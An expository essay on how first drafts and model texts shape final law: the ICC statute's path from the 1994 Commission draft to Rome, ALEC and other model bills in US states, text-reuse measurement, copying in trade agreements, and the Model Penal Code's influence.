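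The study committee met twice in 1995 and went through the Commission's draft issue by issue. Between its sessions, experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to write an alternative. Their hosts were a criminal law institute in the city (ISISC), the International Association of Penal Law (AIDP) and a Max Planck research institute in Freiburg. The AIDP, ISISC and Max Planck Institute's *Draft Statute for an International Criminal Court* (1995) lists mostly professors as its drafters, but also officials from the Austrian and German justice ministries, the Dutch and South African foreign ministries, and the French and Egyptian defence ministries. Two American officials attended as observers and took no part in the drafting.

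The committee's purpose was to replace the Commission's text, but the experts' alternative draft kept as close to the Commission's wording as they could manage. They marked changed articles in bold and gave reasons for the main changes. They also kept the Commission's numbering, adding new articles as 55a, 56a and 57a, so a delegate could lay the two texts side by side. The articles on who may start a case were the most disputed, and the experts ran out of time to agree on a replacement. They left the Commission's articles standing and put a different version at the back as a proposal they had not agreed.

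Cherif Bassiouni, an Egyptian-American law professor, helped to coordinate the drafting at Siracusa. He was also a vice-chairman of the study committee and of the Preparatory Committee that replaced it, and he chaired the drafting committee at Rome in 1998. The Siracusa International Institute, as ISISC is now called, states that its draft went before the Preparatory Committee in 1996. This is good evidence that the text reached the negotiators but weaker evidence that they used it, since a drafting committee normally tidies wording that others have agreed.

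The Preparatory Committee met six times between March 1996 and April 1998 to produce a consolidated text. Its procedure gave the Commission's articles very little protection. The United Nations' *Summary of the Proceedings of the Preparatory Committee* (1996) explains that after the first session the committee annexed delegations' written proposals without discussing them. A government could get its own wording printed beside the Commission's without 67 votes, or even a second supporter. Pace counts more than 50 formal proposals submitted in response to the call to begin drafting.

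By the end of 1997 the committee had drafts from many working groups that did not fit together. Its officers, known as the Bureau, met in the Dutch town of Zutphen from 19 to 30 January 1998 to combine them. They put the articles in order and kept the competing options. The committee's last session, in March and April, added more options, and the resulting version was the base text at Rome.

| Text | Articles | What remained open |
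|---|---|---|
| International Law Commission, July 1994 | 60 | No bracketed alternatives; a blank for the court's location, and dissenting views in the commentary |
| Siracusa draft, July 1995 | 63 | Bracketed placeholder for extra crimes; unagreed proposals at the back |
| Preparatory Committee, spring 1996 | The Commission's 60, with rival proposals | Proposals compiled in six annexes |
| Zutphen draft, January 1998 | 99 | Competing options, many in brackets |
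| Preparatory Committee, April 1998 | 116 | About 1,400 brackets |
| Rome Statute, July 1998 | 128 | None |

The Commission's draft therefore had the advantage of being the base text only at the start. By the time states met in a conference that could vote, they were working from a different document, which had the most disputed points in brackets.

### The clauses that few people fought over

The final statute kept some of the Commission's text, including the phrase reserving the court for "the most serious crimes of concern to the international community". States also kept the Commission's plan for a court that is created by treaty, has an agreement with the United Nations, and steps in where national courts fail. They kept 18 judges serving nine-year terms, with the first group drawing lots for terms of three, six or nine years.

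These numbers are the closest equivalent in the statute to the prices in the experiments, and they did not change. Anchoring may be part of the reason, but it is hard to tell because few governments had any reason to prefer 17 judges or 20. The Commission had also reserved ten seats for judges with criminal trial experience and eight for experts in international law. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (1995), on the study committee's two sessions, records complaints that this was too rigid. The final statute loosened the rule but kept two lists of candidates, with at least nine seats guaranteed to one and five to the other.

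The number of ratifications needed for the treaty to take effect also shows no sign of bargaining towards the middle. In 1995 some delegates suggested 60, and others wanted no more than 20 or 25. The final treaty requires 60.

The disputed clauses changed much more:

| Question | Commission, 1994 | Siracusa, 1995 | Rome Statute, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | A state or the UN Security Council | The same; an unagreed proposal adds the prosecutor | A state, the Council, or the prosecutor with judges' approval |
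| How the Council can stop a case | No case while it is dealing with the situation, unless it gives permission | No such clause | By a resolution, for 12 months at a time |
| Crimes | Genocide, aggression, war crimes, crimes against humanity, and crimes under listed treaties | The same, with the treaty crimes left blank | Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes; aggression once states define it |
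| Definitions of crimes | Left to other sources | In the text | In the text |
| Accepting the court's authority | Crime by crime, except for genocide | The same; the unagreed proposal makes it mostly automatic | Automatic on joining, with one temporary exemption |
| Whose consent a case needs | The state where the crime happened and the state holding the suspect, except for genocide | The same; the unagreed proposal drops the requirement for the main crimes | The state where the crime happened or the suspect's own state |

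### A prosecutor who can open cases

In the Commission's draft, the prosecutor had to wait for a state or the Security Council to bring a complaint. One member suggested giving the prosecutor wider power, but the others thought this inappropriate at that stage of international law. *The International Criminal Court*, by the political scientist Glasius, gives the most detailed account of how this changed, drawing on interviews with campaigners and diplomats. In 1994 Amnesty International recommended letting the prosecutor start investigations, but it did so in the body of a long report, not among its main demands. In August 1995 a few European governments cautiously suggested a more active role for the prosecutor.

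A UN press release from the first Preparatory Committee session, in April 1996, described speakers as almost unanimously opposed to the idea, though an Amnesty observer at the session thought support had grown a good deal. The option would surely have failed under a two-thirds rule, but the committee collected everyone's proposals, so it went into the draft in brackets and had two more years to win support.

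In August 1997 Argentina suggested requiring a panel of judges to approve each investigation the prosecutor opened, to guard against a reckless prosecutor without giving governments a veto. In December Louise Arbour, chief prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, addressed the committee and impressed many delegates. Britain, under a new government, began to soften its position. The like-minded group, a bloc of governments that wanted a strong court, made an independent prosecutor one of its principles, as the coalition had been pressing it to do. According to Pace, the group grew from six or seven states in early 1995 to 42 by December 1997 and nearly 60 at Rome, while the coalition grew to more than 800 organisations.

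The coalition of non-governmental groups never proposed a complete rival statute. Its members wrote commentaries on each version of the official draft, sent experts to join some delegations, and summarised the talks for governments too small to follow them. Some groups also argued that victims should be able to bring cases directly. A coalition member later said that few in the coalition expected states to agree, but the demand made an independent prosecutor seem the less extreme choice. This is close to deliberate anchoring, although the anchor was a proposal that appeared well after the first text.

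At Rome the coalition tallied the positions that delegations stated and published the totals. On the prosecutor, 61 of the 80 states that spoke in one round were in favour, and in the next count 63 were in favour and 13 against. Richard Dicker of Human Rights Watch thought these counts were the groups' greatest contribution, because delegates could see that the position was winnable and tell their capitals so. The United States circulated a paper warning that complaints would overwhelm the prosecutor, and an American lawyers' group wrote a 28-page reply within two days.

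Glasius's book concludes that the statute would not have included an independent prosecutor without the campaign. The book is sympathetic to the campaigners, but diplomats gave similar accounts. The conference chairman, Philippe Kirsch, and a Canadian colleague listed the prosecutor's power among the features that might not have appeared without pressure from the groups. This more cautious claim seems right, since Argentina's proposal and the example of the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutors also mattered. The episode is evidence against a strong anchoring effect. The first text did not give the prosecutor this power, and nearly all the early speakers reportedly agreed with it, but four years later most governments wanted the prosecutor to have the power.

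### How the Security Council can stop a case

Under the Commission's draft, the court needed the Security Council's permission to start a prosecution arising from a situation that the Council was handling as a threat to peace. Any of the five permanent members could have blocked such a prosecution by vetoing that permission. Most states that spoke on the clause in 1997 wanted to delete it, but the permanent members, above all the United States and France, insisted on keeping it.

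Lionel Yee, who led Singapore's delegation, kept the clause but reversed its effect, so that the court could go ahead unless the Security Council passed a resolution asking it to stop. A single permanent member could then veto a request to stop, where before it could have vetoed the prosecution. The Council's membership and voting rules were the same in both versions, but the job of collecting votes had moved to the states that wanted to block a case, as in the example of the 40 votes.

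The Siracusa draft had solved the problem more simply, by keeping the Security Council's power to refer cases and omitting the paragraph on blocking them. The experts gave no reason for the change. The major human rights groups also argued, until the conference opened, that the blocking power should be deleted. By the last week of the conference, 53 states supported a power to block cases for 12 months, on Yee's model, 14 wanted no blocking power and 5 would have let the Council set the time limit. The human rights groups left the subject out of their final joint appeal.

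So the Security Council kept a power to stop cases, as in the first text, although most states had once preferred to give it none. Anchoring would predict this result, but it would also be expected in a negotiation where five powerful governments cared intensely about one clause. The court's history is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The list of crimes

The Commission listed crimes without defining them. There was a respectable argument for this at the time. Prefontaine (1996), director of a Canadian law reform centre, feared in *The Proposed International Criminal Court* that arguing over definitions could overwhelm the project. But most delegates thought a criminal court needed exact definitions, and they wrote them in, as the Siracusa experts had done the year before.

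It is hard to show that delegates took their definitions from Siracusa. The United Nations summary of the 1996 session mentions the Siracusa text, but on the narrower question of which kinds of people could be guilty of each crime. The Siracusa text and the final statute both copy the definition of genocide from the 1948 convention against it, so the match is not evidence that one borrowed from the other. They differ on crimes against humanity. The Siracusa experts followed the statute of the UN tribunal for Rwanda, which counted an attack on civilians only if it was made on national, political, ethnic, racial or religious grounds, and the experts added cultural grounds. At Rome, states required such grounds only for the crime of persecution. The experts had also suggested considering war crimes in civil wars, which the final statute covers. Here too, according to Kirsch and his colleague,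 pressure from non-governmental groups may have been decisive.

The treaty crimes, including drug trafficking and terrorism, dropped out. This must have been galling for Trinidad and Tobago, which had revived the idea of a court in 1989 to try drug traffickers. Proposals to restore these crimes never attracted much support, and the conference adopted only a resolution asking a later meeting to consider them.

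Aggression lasted better, though in 1996 Prefontaine had the impression that most delegates wanted to drop it, partly because they could not agree on a definition or on the Security Council's role. It stayed on the list of crimes, but the court could not try anyone for it until states had agreed on a definition. They did so in 2010, and the court could first apply that definition in 2018. Aggression's place in the first text probably helped keep it on the list, but many governments also had their own reasons for wanting it there.

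### Whose consent the court needs

Many negotiators confused two questions. One was whether a state that joined the treaty would automatically accept the court's authority over every crime in it. The Commission proposed automatic acceptance only for genocide, and would have let each state choose which other crimes to accept and for how long. Prefontaine thought this scheme was necessary to attract members and called proposals for wider automatic authority "unrealistic". Two years later, states adopted automatic authority for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The one concession, made to France, let a state exempt itself from the court's authority over war crimes for seven years when it joined. By the time Glasius wrote, only France and Colombia had used this exemption.

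The other question was which states must have agreed before the court could try a particular person. Suppose a soldier from country A commits crimes in country B against people from country D, and the police in country C arrest him. For anything except genocide, the Commission required the consent of both B and C. In 1997 France proposed requiring the consent of all four. South Korea kept France's list but required the consent of only one of the four. Germany wanted to require no consent, because it held that such crimes concern every state. The United States insisted on the consent of A, the soldier's own country.

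In the fourth week at Rome, Kirsch's Bureau published a paper of options that left out Germany's, and twenty-three states expressed regret. A conference newspaper pointed out that South Korea's compromise had become one of the two extremes, which made a British proposal close to the Commission's look like the middle. Glasius thinks that stronger lobbying by non-governmental groups could have kept the German option in the paper. But the groups had not taken a joint position on consent until just before the conference, and they never settled whether to back Germany or South Korea. The arguments were also too technical to turn easily into a public demand.

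South Korea's version lost, although 85 per cent of the states that took a position in the last week supported it and only 11 states spoke for the alternatives.

### The package on the last night

In the final days, the five permanent members of the Security Council secretly worked out a joint position on jurisdiction, and Germany privately answered with a counter-proposal. Kirsch then wrote a complete text and presented it the night before the conference ended. Pace and Kenneth Roth of Human Rights Watch had met Canada's foreign minister that March to ask for stronger leadership from the like-minded group, and Pace believes this probably helped to bring Kirsch to Rome. Kirsch's text included the independent prosecutor the coalition wanted, but it kept only two of the four countries whose consent would have been enough under the South Korean clause. The country where the crime happened or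 the suspect's own country could still give consent, but the country holding the suspect no longer could. Amnesty complained that the court would need the consent of a dictator's own government to try him.

The package was less than a day old, but it was far harder to change than the Commission's draft had been. India proposed deleting the Council's blocking power, among other changes. The United States proposed protecting official missions from prosecution without their own state's consent. Other delegations responded to both proposals with motions to take no action, which normally need only a simple majority, and both motions passed easily. The conference then adopted the whole text by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions.

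Some campaigners did not realise that the text was final and spent part of the last day criticising clauses they thought they could still improve. Based on the coalition's own count, an amendment to restore South Korea's clause might have won two-thirds of the votes. But the governments that would have had to propose it belonged to the like-minded group, which spent that day persuading other delegations not to reopen any part of the text.

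## How wording is copied from one legislature or treaty to the next

The landmine campaign and the supporters of the criminal court each had a single negotiation in which to get their wording adopted, but a group that wants to change US state law can offer the same text to 50 legislatures. It needs a member of each legislature to introduce the bill. If the bill fails in one state, the group can still try the others, and once a few states have passed it, legislators elsewhere may copy the statute without speaking to the group that wrote it.

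### From model to statute

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a business-backed group founded by conservative activists in 1973, seems to have supplied model bills to legislators on a larger scale than any other group. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, put its membership at about 2,000 state lawmakers, roughly a third of all those in office and most of them Republicans. Legislators and companies share task forces on subjects such as tax or criminal justice. A task force drafts a model bill and votes on it, ALEC's board approves it, and member legislators introduce it in their own states.

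The New York Times found from meeting minutes that ALEC's corporate members sometimes killed drafts that most of the lawmakers preferred, although ALEC says that legislators have the final say over its models. ALEC's policy director has said that outsiders, including companies and their lawyers, write most of the bills. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings to "disguise them a little bit" and present them as his own.

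ALEC's asbestos bill, which 12 states enacted, requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to claim money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company whose product may have made them ill. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the claim can take months or even a year, and that many patients die within a year of diagnosis. Their families can still sue, but for far less. Mark Behrens, the lawyer who explained the bill to Colorado's senators, said it put no new burden on patients and only required them to file the trust claim earlier. He had testified for the bill in at least 13 states, and he co-chaired ALEC's civil justice task force.

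The most widely adopted model came from the Goldwater Institute, the group behind the campus speech bill. Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, approached the institute because it wanted access to experimental drugs. The institute's bill let terminally ill patients try drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, had not fully approved. The chain's consultant thought of the name, "Right to Try", and the two organisations paid for focus groups to test it. The institute planned to get the bill passed in so many states that Congress would have to take notice. Forty-one states passed it, and President Trump signed a federal version in May 2018.

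The bill changed much less than its spread suggests. About 1,000 patients a year were already getting unapproved drugs through an FDA programme that granted more than 90 per cent of requests. Alison Bateman-House, a medical ethicist at New York University, had heard of two people who used the new law. The institute named the same two, plus a Texas doctor who had run a trial with 200 patients.

Liberal groups write models too. The State Innovation Exchange, which grew out of ALICE, is roughly ALEC's counterpart on the left. One of its models bans smoking in workplaces. Other models have included taxes on sugary drinks or a requirement that sex offenders register with the police. According to an opinion column in The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, 42 per cent of the copied bills in the 2019 investigation came from industry, 40 per cent from conservative groups and 16 per cent from liberal ones.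 Hertel-Fernandez told the reporters that progressives had lagged because they had not invested in relationships between legislators and the groups that write the bills.

### Why legislators take the text

Gene Whisnant, a member of Oregon's part-time legislature, said in 2012 that his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week when the legislature was not in session. He called ALEC "a great resource". Some legislatures also meet for only a short time. Wyoming's met for a total of 40 days in 2009 and 2010, while New York's met for 458.

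Hertel-Fernandez bases his explanation on this shortage. Legislators want to pass laws, but a bill needs research, drafting, witnesses and arguments. A group that supplies all of these for business-friendly bills makes them easier to pass than other bills, so a legislator with few resources will pass more of them. ALEC charged legislators $50 a year and companies between $7,000 and $25,000, and corporate members often paid legislators' travel costs. It made no campaign contributions. It sold companies influence over the text of laws in many states at once, and boasted in a members' newsletter that "nowhere else can you get a return that high."

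He tested the idea with an internal ALEC scorecard from 1995, which listed 231 enactments of its model bills across the states, and a survey that asked legislators how they spent their time. His statistical model predicts about two ALEC laws a year in the state whose legislators spent the most time on policy, and 14 in the state whose legislators spent the least.

He then looked at 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those who chaired no committee, and so had less staff help, took about 17 per cent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 per cent for those with three or more committee leadership posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the shares were 35 and 10 per cent, while among the most liberal the difference was too small to detect. About 36 per cent of non-Republican legislators had put their names to an ALEC bill. Patrick Hope, a progressive member of Virginia's legislature,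 thought some of his colleagues did this because they saw the bills as simply "pro-business" and had not heard anyone explain the effect on workers.

These are correlations from a single year. States with small staffs differ from other states in many ways, and Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that he had no natural experiment to separate the causes. The interviews make the explanation more convincing, since legislators, ALEC's leaders and its critics all described the same shortage.

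### How software finds copied wording

Researchers measure text reuse by comparing documents passage by passage. Suppose an interest group's model has this clause:

> The owner of a public pool shall post the results of each water test at the main entrance within one day.

A state bill has this one:

> The operator of a public pool shall post the results of each water test on its website within one week.

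The software first lists every run of six consecutive words in each clause. The model has 21 words and so 16 runs: "The owner of a public pool", "owner of a public pool shall", and so on. The bill has 20 words and 15 runs. Seven runs appear in both, and because they overlap, they join into one shared passage of 12 words, from "of a public pool" to "each water test". "Within one" also appears in both, but two words are too few to count. Dividing the 12 shared words by the model's 21 gives a score of 57 per cent. The researcher then has to choose a cut-off, and this bill counts as copied at 50 per cent but not at 80.

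Small edits can change the score a lot in a text this short. If the bill's drafter had written "must" instead of "shall", the shared passage would break in two, only the seven-word second part would be long enough to count, and the score would fall to 33 per cent. In a 20-page bill, by contrast, changing the deadline from one day to one year would hardly affect the score, although it might be the only change that pool owners cared about.

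The 2019 investigation used a version of this method, which the Center for Public Integrity describes in a separate article. A dozen reporters collected more than 2,100 model texts from groups' websites, news coverage and interviews. The software compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword such as "guns", and it reduced words to their roots so that "walked" matched "walking". Each pair got a score out of 100, based on the longest shared passage and on the numbers of shared passages of at least five and at least ten words. From nearly 1 million bills, the reporters counted only those scoring 80 or more, which gave a total of at least 10,000 copied bills. They estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were probably also copied.

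Other researchers ignore word order and compare how often each word appears. Write the word counts of two texts as lists of numbers, A and B. Their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching counts, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths:

cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢBᵢ / (√Σ Aᵢ² × √Σ Bᵢ²)

The cosine similarity of the two pool clauses is 21 / √(29 × 24), or about 0.80, where 1 means identical word counts. The sequence method scored the same pair at 57 per cent, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. Words like "pool" and "water" also raise the cosine similarity of any two laws on the same subject, since both will use them.

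### Who copies, and from whom

Hansen, Jansa and Gray applied the cosine method to nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014 (*Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, 2018). They compared each state's law with the most similar law already passed elsewhere. States with less professional legislatures, those with shorter sessions, lower pay and fewer staff, copied more. Their model predicts that a law in California, which has the most professional legislature, would score about 21 points lower out of 100 for similarity than the same law in New Hampshire, which has the least. When they tested staff spending, session length and pay together, only staff spending still made a clear difference. A second test with looser statistical assumptions did not confirm that result, so the evidence for staff spending in particular is suggestive at best.

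Careless copying can produce flawed bills and laws. The governor of Missouri vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Two provisions that Indiana borrowed for a religious freedom law together allowed businesses to discriminate against gay and transgender people, and the state had to amend the law soon after passing it.

A state that passes a law with familiar wording may have copied it from an interest group or from a neighbour that passed it first. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, compared state laws with groups' models and with one another to trace who copied whom. They found that many laws copied heavily from the models, which came from groups across the political spectrum. Their work also suggested that states with term limits borrow more, presumably because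 their legislators have less time to build expertise, but Hansen and colleagues found no reliable effect across the 12 policies they studied.

*Text as Policy* tests sequence matching on 500,000 state bills. Sponsors with similar politics introduced bills with more text in common, which suggests that the method detects something real. Republicans' bills also resembled one another across states more than Democrats' did. ALEC's size may be part of the reason, though matching bills to each other can't establish that.

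### How often copied bills become law

Three counts allow a rough estimate of how often bills based on models become law. ALEC claimed 115 laws from 826 introductions in 2009. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* uses nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobby, evidently ALEC, to estimate how many state bills drew on them between 1995 and 2013. The third count comes from the 2019 investigation. For comparison with ordinary bills, a San Jose Mercury News analysis of California in 2007 and 2008 found that about 20 per cent of the bills that lawmakers wrote alone became law, against about half of those from outside groups, according to California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature*.

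| Bills | Introduced | Became law | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC models, 2009, by ALEC's count | 826 | 115 | 14% |
| Leaked business proposals, 1995–2013 | 10,370 | 1,573 | 15% |
| Any known model, 2010–2018 | At least 10,000 | More than 2,100 | About 21% |
| California, lawmakers' own bills, 2007–08 | About 2,800 | About 560 | About 20% |
| California, bills from outside groups, 2007–08 | More than 1,800 | About 900 | About 50% |

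Copied bills seem to pass no more often than ordinary ones, and possibly a little less often. The comparison is crude because states differ greatly in how many bills they pass. A better test would compare copied and locally written bills on the same subject in the same legislature. Legislators may introduce many copied bills they do not intend to fight for because a ready-made text is so easy to introduce.

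Whether a copied bill passes may depend more on who wrote the model. According to the column in The Gazette, industry models supplied 54 per cent of the copied bills that became law. If so, about 26 per cent of the bills copied from industry models passed, compared with about 16 per cent of the other copied bills.

### Sponsored bills in California

The outside groups in the last row are called sponsors in California. After a legislator agrees to carry a bill, its sponsors often write the talking points, lead the testimony at hearings and work to get it passed, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. Ken Cooley, who was carrying a bill to make the state's climate law friendlier to business, readily said that he had not written it, explaining, "I am certainly not an energy expert." KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting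 Bills for Influential Groups* reported that the legislature's own lawyers also draft bills unofficially for interest groups at public expense.

Kroeger, in *Groups as Lawmakers*, examined the official analyses of Californian bills from 1993 to 2014. Forty per cent of the bills introduced listed an outside sponsor, as did more than 60 per cent of those that became law. In 2007–08, outside groups wrote about 1,800 of some 4,600 bills (39 per cent) and around 900 of the roughly 1,460 that became law (62 per cent). In the following session, according to Consumer Watchdog, they wrote 37 per cent of bills and more than half of those that became law.

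Selection probably explains some of the difference. Sponsors can pick bills that have a chance and legislators who can pass them, and many sponsors are local governments or state agencies whose bills may attract little opposition. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* names labour unions and liberal public interest groups as the most common sponsors in a legislature that Democrats control. The published shares of sponsored bills are too low, because some sponsors go unlisted and lawmakers sometimes replace a bill's entire contents in the last days of a session.

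California has the best-resourced state legislature in the country, yet outside groups are behind most of its laws. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that legislators rely on outside texts because they lack staff. The theory does fit well the cases where a state adopts a national model with few changes. Where legislators have staff, groups may instead write bills for that particular state and help get them passed, which would be hard to detect by comparing states.

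### Copying between trade agreements

Governments also copy treaty text, mostly from their own earlier agreements. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, studied 211 trade agreements between pairs of countries or blocs, signed from 1954 to 2009. They compared each agreement with the earlier ones, counting any shared sequence of five words as a match. On average, an agreement shared 58 per cent of its text with its closest match, and the median was 69 per cent. Counting only whole matching sentences lowered the overlap by about ten percentage points. Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina were 99 per cent the same.

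Sometimes the copying left obvious errors. The annexes to Canada's 2008 agreement with Peru list goods and services for Colombia, with which Canada was negotiating at the same time. At least 100 of the several hundred agreements covered by one published study took 80 per cent or more of their contents from a single earlier treaty, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019).

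In nearly all the closest matches in wording, one country was a party to both agreements. Allee and Elsig think that governments with few negotiators copy to save effort, while powerful ones copy to spread the rules they prefer. PoliSciData's *New international agreements recycle boilerplate language for efficiency gains* summarises a study in which Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal examined 348 agreements and concluded that saving effort was the main reason for copying. Both motives can be present in one negotiation, since a weaker government may accept a stronger one's standard text to save effort.

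American influence is easiest to see in the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement that the US negotiated with 11 other Pacific countries. *Who Wrote the TPP?* (Allee and Lugg, 2016) compares it with 74 earlier agreements that its members had signed. The ten most similar were all American. The TPP's investment chapter reused about 80 per cent of the wording in past American investment chapters, more than 7,500 words. President Trump rejected the agreement, but the one his government later negotiated with Canada and Mexico follows the TPP's text closely.

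An outside group that offers a model treaty is therefore often competing with the government's previous treaty, which officials know and their lawyers and legislators have already approved. Outsiders presumably have a better chance on a new subject, where there is no earlier agreement to copy.

### Where text matching misleads

Two texts can match because both drew on a third, as the landmine campaign's draft and the final treaty both drew on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Allee and Elsig found that a new agreement often overlapped with its second and third closest matches almost as much as with the closest, which makes it hard to say which of them the negotiators used. A copied mistake is better evidence of the source. Missouri's legislators are very unlikely to have chosen the same wrong statute as ALEC by chance, and the mention of Colombia in a treaty with Peru was surely unintended.

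Because text matching misses ideas put into new words, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin trained software to flag bills that shared a model text's concepts as well as those that shared its wording. Shared concepts are weaker evidence of borrowing than shared wording, since two people can easily have the same idea independently.

The studies also leave out most of the failures, which is a more serious gap for anyone deciding whether to write a model. All 12 of the policies Hansen and colleagues studied had spread, and Allee and Elsig looked only at agreements that governments had signed. The 2019 reporters did have a list of models, but it was incomplete because many groups don't publish theirs. On average, they found about five copied bills and one law for each known model. A few models, including Right to Try, account for dozens of laws each, so the typical model has probably produced none.

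High overlap can also hide a dispute over a few words. *Who Wrote the TPP?* notes that a trade agreement can say a lot in very little text. The TPP was controversial in the US even though its text was close to earlier American agreements, and the post attributes this to disagreement among American groups over what the text should contain. It suggests comparing the TPP with the proposals that interest groups had submitted. This would show which outsiders had shaped the American wording.

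### The complaint about secrecy

Critics object more to the secrecy than to the copying itself. A person can give a legislator a model bill without registering as a lobbyist, and the bill won't appear in a campaign finance report. *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (National Press Foundation, 2022) describes a talk in which Michael Squires, who worked on the 2019 investigation, called this influence "in probably its purest form." Bill titles can also mislead. Few readers would guess from the title "Asbestos Transparency Act" that the bill made it harder for patients to sue.

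Defenders of model bills usually argue that legislators still decide. Bill Meierling of ALEC said that a legislator who fails to represent constituents will answer to voters for it. Charles Siler, who used to work for the Goldwater Institute, thought everything depended on the idea and the people pushing it. Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun control group with very different politics, said of model bills, "This is how all laws are written."

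This fairly answers the charge that companies make the law, but it does not answer the complaint about secrecy, because voters can't hold a legislator responsible for a choice the legislator did not know about. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had signed on to 72 copied bills, more than any other state lawmaker in the investigation. In his chamber, members recruit co-sponsors with short memos that need not include the bill's text or name its author. After the reporters showed him the list, he said he would reconsider his support for two of the bills.

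California has no law requiring legislators to name a bill's sponsor, but they usually do, and even the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds has been named as a sponsor. Bills with a named sponsor pass far more often than others, so being named does not seem to hurt a group much there. But the groups with the most to lose from being named may be the ones that go unnamed.

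## How expert codes gain authority

Much of a model code's authority comes from the reputations of the professors and judges who write it, so they put their names on it, whereas companies that write state bills often prefer that voters not know. The American Law Institute has no votes and no campaign money, yet 34 states rewrote their criminal law under the influence of its Model Penal Code of 1962. A draft treaty on piracy written by a group at Harvard in 1932 shaped the definition that the law of the sea still uses, although no government ever adopted the draft.

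Legislators and diplomats seem to trust such texts for four reasons. Experts write them slowly, in committees where many people can object. They also publish a commentary that gives reasons for each article. The drafters include judges, practising lawyers and officials as well as professors. Courts sometimes rely on the text before any legislature has voted on it.

### Eleven years in committee

The American Law Institute usually writes "restatements", which organize the rules that American courts already apply. It began work on criminal law in 1931, but the Depression and then the Second World War delayed it. *The American Model Penal Code* (Robinson and Dubber, 2007) explains that the Institute thought the existing law too chaotic to restate. A typical state code was an unorganized collection of statutes, each passed after some crime had caught the public's attention. When Congress reformed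 the federal code in 1948, it put the offences in alphabetical order and left much of the work to employees of three law-book publishers. The Institute decided instead to write a new code that states could adapt.

Work resumed in 1951 with funding from a foundation. Herbert Wechsler, a Columbia law professor who had taken part in the Nuremberg trials, was the chief reporter, responsible for the drafts. His team wrote each group of articles with a commentary, and an advisory committee of professors, judges, lawyers, prison officials, psychiatrists and criminologists debated them. The Institute's whole membership then discussed the result, as a "tentative draft", at its annual meeting. This went on every year until 1962, when the members approved a complete text.

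The long procedure gave legislators some assurance that the people who would have to apply the rules had already argued about them, though academics can work much faster, as they did on a health emergency act in 2001. It also gave states time to look at the drafts, and some began to use them before the code was finished. Illinois had a new criminal code in force by 1962.

The procedure also produced advocates for the code. Slobogin (2009) notes in *Introduction to the Symposium on the Model Penal Code's Sentencing Proposals* that scores of lawyers, judges, academics and policymakers took an active part. Some then influenced the law in their own states. Wechsler, for example, sat on the commission that drafted New York's 1967 penal law, which drew heavily on the code.

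### One death and four states of mind

For most crimes, a court has to decide what was going on in the defendant's mind. Over the centuries judges had built up dozens of terms for this, such as "malice aforethought", and often could not agree on what they meant. The code replaced them with four. Suppose a builder on a roof throws a brick into the street and it kills a passer-by:

| State of mind | What the builder was thinking | Offence under the code |
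|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted to kill the passer-by | Murder |
| Knowledge | Only wanted to get rid of the brick, but was practically certain it would kill someone | Murder |
| Recklessness | Knew people walked below and consciously took a substantial, unjustified risk | Manslaughter |
| Negligence | Never thought about people below, though a reasonable person would have | Negligent homicide |

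Recklessness also counts as murder if it is bad enough to show extreme indifference to human life.

The code sets the required state of mind separately for each element of a crime, meaning the conduct, the circumstances and the result. A statute can therefore require purpose for one element and only negligence for another, whereas older law attached one vague state of mind to the whole offence. If the statute does not specify a state of mind, the code requires at least recklessness.

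Robinson and Dubber think these definitions may be the code's most important contribution, and state legislatures readily accepted them. New York kept the traditional word "intentional" but defined it by the defendant's "conscious objective", which is close to the code's definition of purpose.

### What the states left out

The 34 states enacted their new codes between 1962 and 1983. Friedman's *Silent Revolution* (2024) quotes a higher count of about forty jurisdictions. The difference presumably depends on how much influence the code must have had on a jurisdiction for it to be counted. No jurisdiction adopted the whole code.

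Most states refused to give up the felony murder rule. If the builder knocked the brick off by accident while burgling the house, the broadest version of the old rule treats the death as murder, whatever the builder was thinking. Under the code, the court presumes extreme recklessness, but the builder can rebut the presumption. Most states also refused to punish attempted crimes as severely as completed ones. The code does so for all but the most serious offences, because the drafters reasoned that a would-be thief who fails is as dangerous as one who succeeds. Robinson and Dubber attribute the states' refusal to most people's belief that the harm done matters.

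The half of the code on sentencing and prisons had little effect. It gave judges wide discretion and tied release to whether a prisoner had reformed, and American lawmakers later lost faith in both. Other parts became outdated. The code kept the old rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, which states began to abolish in the 1980s. It included no drug offences, and a note in an appendix invited states to add their own.

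US states accepted the American Law Institute's judgement mainly on technical questions, such as how to define recklessness, on which few voters had a view. The Institute's prestige had much less influence on questions the public cared about, such as how to treat killings during a robbery. Similarly, governments negotiating the International Criminal Court's statute kept the number of judges and the length of their terms from the International Law Commission's draft, but rewrote the clauses they cared about.

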